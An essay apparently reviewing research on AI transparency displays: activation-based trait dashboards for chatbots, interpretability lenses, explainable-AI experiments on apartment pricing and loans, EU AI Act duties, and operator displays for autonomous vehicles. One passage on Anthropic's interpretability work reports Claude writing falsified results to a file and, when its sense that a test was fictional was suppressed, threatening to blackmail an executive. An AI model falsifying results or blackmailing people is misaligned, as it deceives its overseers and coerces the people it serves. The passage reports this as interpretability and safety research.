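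The same three researchers improved the method in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They replaced Llama-3.2-3B with the larger Llama-3.1-8B because smaller models had "produced inconsistent conversational behavior". That inconsistency is also a reason to doubt predictions about the smaller model from the prompt alone. They dropped hallucination, reduced the display to six dimensions and recomputed the scores after every user message. R² was now at least 0.90 for all six. Three people also rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings were within about one point, on a ten-point scale, of the level Claude had been asked to write. This check doesn't cover the chatbot's replies either.

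In the follow-up experiment, 246 people chatted with one chatbot without a display and then with a second chatbot. For the second chat, the researchers randomly assigned them to no display, a fixed sunburst computed from the system prompt, or a sunburst that changed during the conversation. The changing version came with a panel showing each trait's history and alerts for the largest shifts. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's traits. Ratings from people with either display were closer to the average activation scores than ratings from people without one (effect size 0.36), and the changing display brought ratings closer than the fixed one did (0.32).

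This result has the same measurement problem. People who have seen a set of numbers will tend to match them better than people who haven't, even if the numbers mean nothing. The random E-meter described earlier would probably pass this test. The researchers reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not copy one reading. That rules out direct copying, but a participant who rates empathy low because they remember mostly low readings is still reporting what the display showed.

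In the first chat, when nobody had a display, participants' ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with the ordinary assistant, on a scale from −1 to 1, and from 0.63 to 0.71 with a role-playing chatbot. The researchers conclude that reading a chatbot's output does not help people understand its underlying behaviour. But people may have judged the behaviour reasonably well while the scores measured something else, which is a further reason for caution.

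Two participants' experiences show why it is hard to decide between these explanations. One asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, although its empathy score had been negative at every turn. The researchers call this the largest possible miss but note that the replies read as supportive, so it is unclear what a participant who wanted supportive replies had missed. The other participant had the fixed chart, which showed mild empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The hidden score had dropped sharply after a question about retirement savings, so here it matched what a person could see in the text. Having independent readers rate the replies without seeing any scores could show which case is more typical.

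### More trust in similar chatbots

In the original experiment, average trust after the chat was 5.60 out of 7 among people who had seen the chart and 5.13 among those who had not, an effect size of 0.46 (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust. They repeat this claim in the abstract of the version published in the proceedings of a conference on intelligent user interfaces (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

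The evidence for this is weak. The group that saw the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though not significantly more. The change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Trust after the chat was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. Ten independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one such result about 40 per cent of the time, but these ten overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. In the follow-up, trust rose significantly among people without a display and did not rise among those with one.

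Evidence that the chart affected people's designs is weaker still. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the chart and 1.58 without it, and the final chatbots scored similarly on every trait. With groups of this size, a difference had to be about 0.63 standard deviations or larger for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so a modest effect could have been missed. Participants still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

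Karny and colleagues suggest that the designs may have stayed the same because an emotional-support chatbot is too easy to design well for a warning about toxicity to matter, and because people may need more than one session to learn to use the chart. They propose adding reminders to think carefully and highlighting the words in the prompt that most influence the scores. Participants in both groups also rated their success in getting the character they wanted at about 6 out of 7, and satisfied people have little reason to revise. Yet the team reports that the chart showed many participants less honesty and more sycophancy than they had expected. If they had believed the chart and cared about those traits, they would probably have made some revisions.

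If the chart does raise trust, that is a benefit in Karny and colleagues' view. In their account, people saw measurable evidence of how their instructions affected the network and became more trusting, but not more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. On this view, transparency is valuable because it "supports informed consent", even if it gives people no more control. Pataranutaporn is more reserved in the MIT interview, saying the finding shows that "transparency alone is not enough", though he hopes such displays will become as common as nutrition labels.

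The chatbots in the two groups had similar scores, so if people trusted the ones with charts more, they did so even though those chatbots were no more honest by the team's own measure. The comparison with consent also depends on accurate information, and the hallucination score is too loosely related to the requested level to help anyone make an informed choice.

The sceptic's case seems stronger the more evenly trust rose across participants. A higher average could still be a benefit if people whose chatbots scored as honest became more trusting and people whose chatbots scored as sycophantic became less so. The team has the data to check this but reports only averages. A third group shown a randomly generated chart would also help measure how much trust people gain just from seeing what looks like the chatbot's inner workings.

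### What newer methods could display

Karny and colleagues took their method from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that the method can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Developers can then monitor the trait or steer the model towards or away from it. A dashboard could therefore offer a gauge and a slider for almost any trait someone can describe, although Neural Transparency has only gauges.

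Researchers have since extracted many more vectors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) began with 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in open-weight models and also tests how far each vector controls behaviour. The researchers add each vector at increasing strengths and classify how expression of the trait changes, then repeat this for two traits at a time. Dashboard designers could use such tests to leave out gauges whose vectors don't affect the replies, and to check whether moving one slider interferes with another.

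A persona-vector display can show only traits that somebody thought to include. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a way to get a list of words instead. Its *Jacobian lens* estimates what a model's activations make it likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations *h* affects the final layer's activations at the same position and at later ones, and average over 1,000 texts:

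J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

They multiply the current activations by J and pass the result through the network's usual last step to get a score for each word. The highest-scoring words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code with a bug that no one had mentioned, and "manipulation" appeared while it wrote falsified results to a file.

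The paper has the kind of evidence about behaviour that Neural Transparency lacks. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in its activations before it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. But after a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language Claude named, but it kept writing in Spanish. A word list might likewise miss flattery that a model produces automatically. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a short piece of text that a model processes), and Anthropic calls it an imperfect tool.

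These experiments were done on models, so they don't show how people would use the readings. Ordinary users could easily misunderstand a list of words. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive, and "fictional" appeared in its activations, apparently because the scenario was obviously staged. When the researchers suppressed this and related patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. But "fictional" also appears when Claude is just playing a character, as many people who design a companion have asked it to do.

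## Experiments that open a decision model to its user: apartment prices and loans

Nobody has an independent measure of how empathetic a chatbot is, so when people disagreed with Neural Transparency's trait scores, it was hard to tell whether the people or the scores were wrong. Experiments with a formula for apartment prices avoid this problem because researchers can compare people's estimates with real sale prices. They can also show the whole formula on the screen, so if people still decide badly, an inaccurate display cannot be the reason.

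Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants. They preregistered all four, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. The final version came out in 2021.

### One pricing formula shown in four ways

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all apartments, so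 the four groups with a model differed almost only in how the screen presented it.

The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, this gives $700,000 + $1,140,000 − $260,000 = $1,580,000. People with visible weights saw the parts of this calculation, while people with hidden weights saw only the prediction, rounded to $1.6 million. The apartment had sold for $1.75 million. The eight-feature model kept the same two weights and added six more, for facts such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway, but these barely changed the predictions.

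Anyone who reads the formula can find a flaw in it, because each bathroom adds $350,000 however few bedrooms there are. To test users with this flaw, the team invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000, so the model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few people in a one-bedroom apartment would want.

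Participants first practised on ten apartments and saw the real price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. Two of the twelve had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The team always showed these last because people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### Predicting the model, following it and noticing its mistakes

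Let *m* be the model's prediction, *g* a person's guess at that prediction, and *e* her own estimate of the price. The gap |m − g| measures how well she can predict the model, and |m − e| measures how closely she follows it. If she guesses $1.4 million, the model predicts $1.6 million and she then estimates $1.5 million, |m − g| is $200,000 and |m − e| is $100,000. A small |m − e| is usually good for an ordinary apartment, but for the apartment with three bathrooms a large one is good because it shows that she has corrected the model's mistake.

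People who could see the two-feature formula could calculate its output themselves, and they predicted it significantly better than the other groups. But they did not follow their model any more closely on the ten ordinary apartments than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5), although the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. People in all four groups were more accurate than people without a model but less accurate than the model alone, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

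People who saw the two-feature formula also said they were more confident in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the display had not changed what people did, so a researcher who used only a questionnaire might have wrongly concluded that it increased reliance.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The team had invented this apartment, so it has no true sale price, but people without a model also thought it was worth less than the model's price. The other unusual apartment was real and had two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model on this apartment, although a later analysis found that people who could see the weights estimated its price less accurately.

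The second experiment recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices. Showing people how the model worked again helped them predict its output, did not make them follow it more closely, and made them worse at correcting the three-bathroom mistake. The difference in stated confidence did not recur.

### Information overload and a warning that removed the problem

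The third experiment did not find the harmful effect. In this version, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The team calculated the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = |e₂ − e₁| / |m − e₁|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People did not give significantly more weight to the visible two-feature formula than to the hidden eight-feature one. More importantly, people who could see the model's coefficients were this time about as good as the others at correcting its predictions for the unusual apartments.

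Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for the difference. One is *information overload*, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment, so they miss its odd layout. People in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without these numbers. The other is *anchoring*, the pull of a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the model's weights had correctly guessed a very high figure, while those who couldn't had guessed a lower one because they wrongly assumed its prediction would reflect the layout.

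The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, did not ask participants to make their own guess first. Half of them saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights again did worse on two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms (p < 0.001 for both), so the harm does not depend on anchoring to one's own guess. With the warning, people moved further from the inflated prices, and showing the weights made no significant difference.

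This fits the overload account but does not establish it. The display in the fourth experiment had only two weights and a constant, which is little information to cause overload. Overload should also have made the odd layout harder to notice with eight weights than with two, but the team found no strong effect of the number of features on people's ability to detect mistakes. Perhaps a price looks justified when the screen shows how it adds up, and people question it only once they have a reason to. A warning would help in either case. To test which explanation is right, an experimenter could hide the apartment's details after each estimate and ask how many bathrooms it had. People who were overloaded would not know, while people who had accepted the calculation would.

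The ordinary apartments provide better evidence of overload. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least closely and made the largest errors in price. The team noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and working out where the model would fail, and they do not conclude that visible weights are useless. Someone auditing a formula has time to look for such problems, unlike someone pricing apartments one after another for a flat fee of $2.50. A company could therefore give the weights to its auditors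 and the warnings to its staff.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a conversation

Most models are too complicated to show in full, so dashboards usually offer several partial explanations. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested such a dashboard at Delft University of Technology with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applicants. For each applicant, they saw eleven facts, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an AI system's advice and decided again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

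One group received only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five tabs. These showed how each feature affects credit decisions in general, how much each feature contributed to this decision, the smallest change to the application that would reverse it, the AI's decision on an edited application, and a path through a decision tree. The third group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot with buttons. The fourth group's version of this chatbot also compared the explanations with the three features the person had called most important. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which chose among the five explanations and put them into words.

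Aishwarya (2023), in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, reported an earlier version of the study with 245 participants, the combined size of the first four groups. The published paper adds a follow-up, outside the preregistered plan, with the 61 people who used GPT-4.

The table gives averages in per cent, except for the time. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice adopted by people who were initially wrong, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice resisted by people who were initially right. The "no discernment" row is calculated with Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for people who cannot tell good advice from bad, which here is 30 + 0.4 × agreement.

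| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Chat using the person's criteria | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 89 |
| Correct final decisions | 62 | 65 | 67 | 64 | 63 |
| Expected with no discernment | 60 | 64 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Relative AI reliance | 35 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 57 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 11 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

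All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI significantly more often and resist its wrong advice significantly less often. Compared with advice alone, only the scripted chat significantly increased how often people adopted right advice. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059), and the small gain with the dashboard is about what the extra agreement alone would produce. People with the GPT-4 chat were slightly less accurate than people who couldn't tell right advice from wrong would be. Each person received only about three wrong recommendations, so these averages rest on few decisions, but the fall in self-reliance is large.

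People with the GPT-4 chat took almost three times as long as people who had only the advice, so they didn't simply ignore the explanations, but their accuracy was about the same. A lender would spend much more time on decisions with no visible benefit.

According to the paper's abstract, people understood the AI better and trusted it more with the conversational interface than with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in either understanding or trust. The thesis had also concluded that the two interfaces did not differ significantly in understanding, trust or reliance. Adding explanations therefore seems to matter more than whether they appear in tabs or in a scripted chat.

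### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues think the extra overreliance may come from the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Someone may be sure she knows how a zip works until she has to explain it. Likewise, a participant who has read that credit history counted most may feel she understands the AI, although she could not say which applicants it will misjudge. This feeling makes her more willing to accept its advice but no better at finding its errors.

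A language model could strengthen this illusion because it turns charts into fluent text and answers follow-up questions. The text may sound equally plausible whether the advice is right or wrong. Participants also named the three features they considered most important, and those with the GPT-4 chat matched the AI's own ranking significantly less well than people with any other kind of explanation. Although they knew less about what drove the AI's decisions, they resisted its wrong advice least often.

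But He and colleagues did not measure the illusion, and some of their results fit it poorly. If the GPT-4 chat had given people a stronger feeling of understanding, they should probably have trusted the AI more than the other groups with explanations did. The GPT-4 group's trust ratings tended to be lower, though not significantly. The group's self-reliance was significantly lower than with advice alone or the dashboard, but He and colleagues report no significant difference from the scripted chat, the fairest comparison for judging what the language model added. Researchers could test for the illusion directly by asking people to rate their understanding of the AI, predict its decisions on new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. If the illusion is at work, the second rating should be lower.

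Another possible reason is that an explanation of a decision mostly gives reasons for that decision. If the AI wrongly rejects an applicant, a list of the features that led to the rejection reads like a case for rejecting her. This may persuade people even if they don't overestimate how well they understand the system.

### Revealing the answer and the explanation separately

The Delft participants saw the advice and the explanations at the same stage. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed them one after the other to 27 master's students solving visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. For each puzzle, students chose an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines written by a language model or a heatmap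 of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's answer.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 37.0 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became significantly more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose significantly only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they would have concluded that the explanation was the helpful part. Even when the AI was wrong and the explanation could have exposed the error, accuracy was 33.7 per cent both before and after the students saw the explanation.

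Cohen and colleagues tested 27 participants and did not calculate beforehand how many they needed, so they could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. However, they got a similar result when they gave similar puzzles to 100 other students, each of whom saw only one kind of support. Accuracy was 24.6 per cent without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it, and nothing they added to the AI's answer made a significant difference.

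They then found nearly the opposite with written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5 per cent, well above the AI's own 60 per cent. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2 against 62.5 per cent) and also replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5 against 27.5 per cent). A general increase in agreement can't explain this, because it would have made them reject fewer wrong answers. There were only 20 students in each group, but the difference is large, and it suggests that explanations can inform people as well as persuade them.

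### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a theory that can explain both kinds of result. They argue that people choose, not necessarily consciously, between following the AI and making the effort to check it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

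A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, the AI is wrong with probability *q*, and finding the right answer for oneself costs an average effort of *C*. Following the AI gives (1 − q)V on average, and checking gives V − C, so checking is worthwhile when

C < qV

Suppose a right answer is worth 20 units of effort and the AI is wrong one time in five. Checking the AI's answer then gains a person 4 units on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than that. If she can solve an easy problem with 1 unit of effort, she will check the answer with or without an explanation. If a hard problem takes 10 units to solve, she will follow the AI unless an explanation makes checking easier. Suppose the explanation lets her test the answer with 1 unit of effort. She still has to solve the problem herself the one time in five that the answer is wrong,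 which adds 2 units on average. The total is 3 units, so she will now check the answer to the hard problem, which is the only one where the explanation changes her behaviour.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but not in mazes of 10 by 10, as the theory predicts. The researchers also expected a reduction in mazes of 25 by 25 but did not find one, so the theory does not specify exactly how hard a task must be for the highlighted path to reduce overreliance.

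Other studies in the series varied how much effort the explanation took to use. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more work to follow than a highlighted line, and a line that turns blue after crossing a wall takes less work than either. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. People also overrelied less when the researchers paid more for right answers. A fixed bias toward overreliance would be hard to square with this result, which also suggests that studies with a small flat fee may overstate how often people overrely when a decision matters to them.

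The explanation must also make errors visible. A path that crosses a wall proves that the AI's answer is not justified. The apartment formula does not meet this condition. A user can easily multiply three bathrooms by $350,000, but this checks only the model's arithmetic, not whether a third bathroom is worth $350,000. Similarly, a chart of the features behind a loan rejection shows why the AI rejected the applicant but not whether she would have repaid.

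The condition may also explain Cohen and colleagues' results. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the written question, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the tasks. Even for a verbal task, checking a long reasoning trace could take as much effort as answering the question.

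Errors were easy to spot in the mazes because the researchers designed every wrong path to cross a wall, whereas an error may not be visible in a real system's explanation. Still, a loan dashboard could make some checks easier. It could show the income figure the AI used next to the payslip it came from, so that the loan officer would notice a misplaced digit. It could also warn her, as in the apartment experiment, that the system's training data included few applicants like this one. Both features would help her find cases where the advice has a weak basis, although they wouldn't show whether the applicant will repay.

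### What European law requires for credit scoring

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including suitable interface tools. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override it. Article 86 gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in it and of the main elements of the decision.

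According to the National Law Review, an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in another chapter and applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. However, it concerns only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected applicant can already rely on Article 86.

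A display alone would not meet these requirements. It could help a loan officer interpret the output, but Article 13 also requires written instructions. For Article 14, the Delft results are a warning. The dashboard was the kind of interface tool the law mentions, yet people who used it resisted wrong advice about half as often. The law does not require an experiment, but a lender could test its oversight by mixing past applications that the AI misjudged into its officers' training and counting how many they catch. The lender should also include applications that the AI judged correctly, to measure underreliance.

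Article 86 concerns the applicant, who never sees the officer's screen. A letter to the applicant could include some of the dashboard's content, such as the features that counted most against the application. The lender would also have to explain what role the AI played, which a chart of features does not show. If officers recorded their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice, as the Delft participants did, there would be evidence of whether the advice changed those decisions.

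## Displays for operators who supervise autonomous vehicles

Armed forces want one operator to control many unmanned vehicles, so software has to do most of the planning. The operator has to approve or reject plans while the vehicles are moving and new messages are coming in, and needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. Military researchers in the United States and Australia have studied what the operator's display should show. Several of their experiments counted how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, which the studies of chatbot dashboards did not do.

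### Three levels of information about a plan

The best-known guide for these displays is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) of the US Army Research Laboratory set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An agent here is software that plans and acts with some independence. *Situation awareness* is Endsley's term for a person's knowledge of a changing environment, which involves noticing what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model applies these three steps to the operator's knowledge of the agent.

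Level 1 shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 shows the outcomes it predicts, its chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are. In the invented example below, an agent plans a search for a missing boat.

| Level | What the display shows | A mistake the operator might notice |
|---|---|---|
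| 1. Goals and actions | Drone 2 will search the harbour. A dashed line marks its route. | The boat was last seen outside the harbour. |
| 2. Reasoning | Drone 1 is nearer but has no infrared camera, and there is fog. | The ground crew fitted Drone 1 with an infrared camera this morning. |
| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | Drone 2 should arrive in 12 minutes. It is uncertain how the fog will affect its speed. | The tide will carry the boat out to sea within 10 minutes. |

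In each row, the operator can notice the mistake only if she has information the agent lacks. The display shows her which of the things she knows are relevant.

Displays can show much of this information graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more opaque if its equipment suits the task. Drone 1 would be large but faint, so the operator could see why the agent had passed over the nearest vehicle. Chen and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty with ranges and graphics rather than probabilities alone, which people often misread. For example, an increase from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but the same increase written as odds is from 19:1 to 99:1.

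Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They also warn that more information may increase the operator's workload.

Their aim is appropriate reliance, so they do not expect a more transparent display to increase trust. If it reveals that the agent is unreliable, trust should fall. They also note that when there are more than two options, an operator may rightly reject a bad plan but replace it with another bad one. A display that shows the agent's mistakes does not necessarily help the operator find a better plan.

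The SAT model covers only the system model. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an earlier framework by Lyons that also included the user model. Lyons proposed that a robot should tell its operator what it has inferred about her, for example that she is tired, so that it could recommend taking over more of the work. The experiments below all tested displays of the system model.

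### The IMPACT experiments

IMPACT was a US defence project to build a control station from which one person could supervise several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The operator or the software chose a "play", a template for a common manoeuvre, and the software worked out the details. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants received a mission and chose between Plan A, which an AI agent recommended, and Plan B. They had to consider the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, the commander's intent, and incoming intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant.

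Mercado and colleagues compared three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainty, with a transparent wedge and a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The table gives the results as percentages. The first column is calculated from the increases that Bhaskara reports.

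| | Basic plan | Reasoning added | Uncertainty also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 87 | 89 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55 | 67 | 81 |

Showing the reasoning led people to accept more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. The uncertainty information significantly increased how often people rejected wrong recommendations but made little difference to how often they accepted right ones. These participants seem to have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, since suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of the right ones too.

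Bhaskara does not report how often the agent was wrong, and the overall success rate depends on it. If the agent was wrong in one mission out of four, people would have chosen the right plan in 71 per cent of missions with the basic display, 82 per cent when the display added the reasoning, and 87 per cent when it also added the uncertainty. Someone who always accepted the agent's recommendation would have been right in 75 per cent of missions, which is better than people would have done with the basic display but worse than with either of the others.

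Along with these gains, Mercado and colleagues found no significant differences between the displays in response times or workload ratings. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. This is an unusually good result, but the experiment made it easier for a display to help, because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. In practice, a plan is often wrong because the information behind it is wrong, and the display will then show the same wrong information.

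Stowers and colleagues followed this with an experiment comparing three displays. The first showed the agent's reasoning, the second added the predicted success of each plan, and the third also added the agent's uncertainty. Each uncertainty statement included something the agent did not know and the assumption it had made about it. For example, the agent did not know how long a search for a man would take, so it assumed the search would be short. This seems better than stating only what is unknown, because the operator can disagree with an assumption. According to Bhaskara, people accepted correct recommendations most often with the third display and least often with the first, but they also rated the third the least usable. The original report includes no statistical tests for these comparisons, so they are weak evidence about both performance and usability.

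### A display that reproduces the agent's mistakes

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a display that repeated the agent's mistakes. They trained 131 Australian undergraduates to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. These factors had different weights in each mission, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. A decision aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right in 75 per cent of missions. Participants had up to 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

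Every participant used two displays, each for 100 missions. The simpler one showed how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, the conditions it took into account and the scores it calculated, so this display roughly covered all three levels of the SAT model.

The Recommender made mistakes by leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect, and the fuller display showed these mistakes. For example, the first vehicle might need 20 minutes without rain and the second 24, but rain on the first vehicle's path adds 6 minutes. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, its graph shows a 20-minute bar with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain on the path. A participant who compares the graph with the map can see that the bar should be 26 minutes and that the second vehicle is faster.

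Participants with the fuller display accepted right advice more often, but did not reject wrong advice more often. In a *Correction*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) give averages of 0.86 for the simpler display and 0.91 for the fuller one. They do not name the measure, but it is almost certainly the share of right advice that people accepted, because every other outcome either used a different scale or did not differ between the displays. With 75 correct recommendations in every 100 missions, an increase of five percentage points means about four more good decisions.

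The paper's title says that transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, and its abstract warns that it can also make people more inclined to agree with advice. In this experiment, one change in behaviour accounts for both findings. Tatasciore and colleagues measured how well people told right from wrong advice with *d′*, and their readiness to agree with *c*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

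A higher d′ (better discrimination) does not have to mean that people catch more errors, because d′ also rises when they accept more of the right advice and the same share of the wrong advice. *H* is the share of right advice a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. When *H* rises from 0.86 to 0.91, z(H) rises from 1.08 to 1.34. If *F* stays the same, d′ rises by 0.26 and c falls by 0.13 (more readiness to agree). These figures are approximate because the researchers calculated both measures for each person before averaging.

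Participants also decided faster with the fuller display, found the work easier and trusted the Recommender more. The faster decisions suggest that they did not use the graphs for a thorough check. This may be because errors were harder to spot than in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. A highlighted path that runs through a wall is obviously wrong, whereas people notice a missing rain symbol only if they look for it. Even participants who found an error could not conclude that the advice was wrong, because in 10 per cent of the missions where the advice was right, the Recommender made a mistake that did not affect its choice. Participants had to work out whether the mistake mattered, and they may have found it easier to glance at which vehicle had more "better" labels.

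Whether the fuller display is better depends on the job. If rejecting a good plan wastes fuel, four more good decisions per 100 missions are worth having. If accepting a bad plan loses a vehicle and its cargo, the display has not reduced the main risk, and the operator's higher trust might make her less careful later.

### Why added confidence information gave no net gain

About half of the participants also saw a confidence label on each of the Recommender's recommendations. Those labelled "highly confident" were right 90 per cent of the time, and those labelled "somewhat confident" 60 per cent. The two labels appeared equally often, so about four in five wrong recommendations carried the weaker one. Yet participants who saw the labels did no better on any measure than those who did not.

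The confidence label affected participants' decisions. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and found the work harder. When it was highly confident, the opposite happened. Tatasciore and colleagues conclude that the effects on handling right and wrong advice roughly cancelled out. The label changed how readily people agreed, but it did not significantly change how well they told right advice from wrong.

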